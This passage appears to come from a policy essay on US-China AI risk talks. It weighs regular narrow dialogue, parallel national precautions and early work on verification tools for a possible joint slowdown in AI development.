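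Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, are more concerned with keeping any dialogue going. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such cases that talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical out of them. The AI talks have not been regular so far. The Chinese announcement of August 2024 pointed to a second round, but in May 2026 the presidents had to agree again to hold a dialogue.

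The two countries could also work in parallel, each taking similar precautions at home without a treaty. The Tsinghua scholar, who considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic, suggests a small version in which each side runs its own exercise on the same AI crisis. Parallel work reveals fewer secrets than joint work and lets either government start at once. But it cannot reassure a government that suspects its rival of adopting the precautions without carrying them out.

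The most ambitious advice is for the US and China to prepare now for slowing AI development together. Amodo wants them to have verification tools ready in case they choose to slow down, and several of those tools will take years to build. The two governments could fund this work while still disagreeing about whether to slow down.

Studying verification in advance has political consequences. The experts' success in 1958 put the American government under pressure to stop testing, and an administration that rejects global control of AI has reason to expect similar pressure. But if it refuses to study verification and later decides that it wants a limit, it will have to negotiate without knowing what either side could detect.
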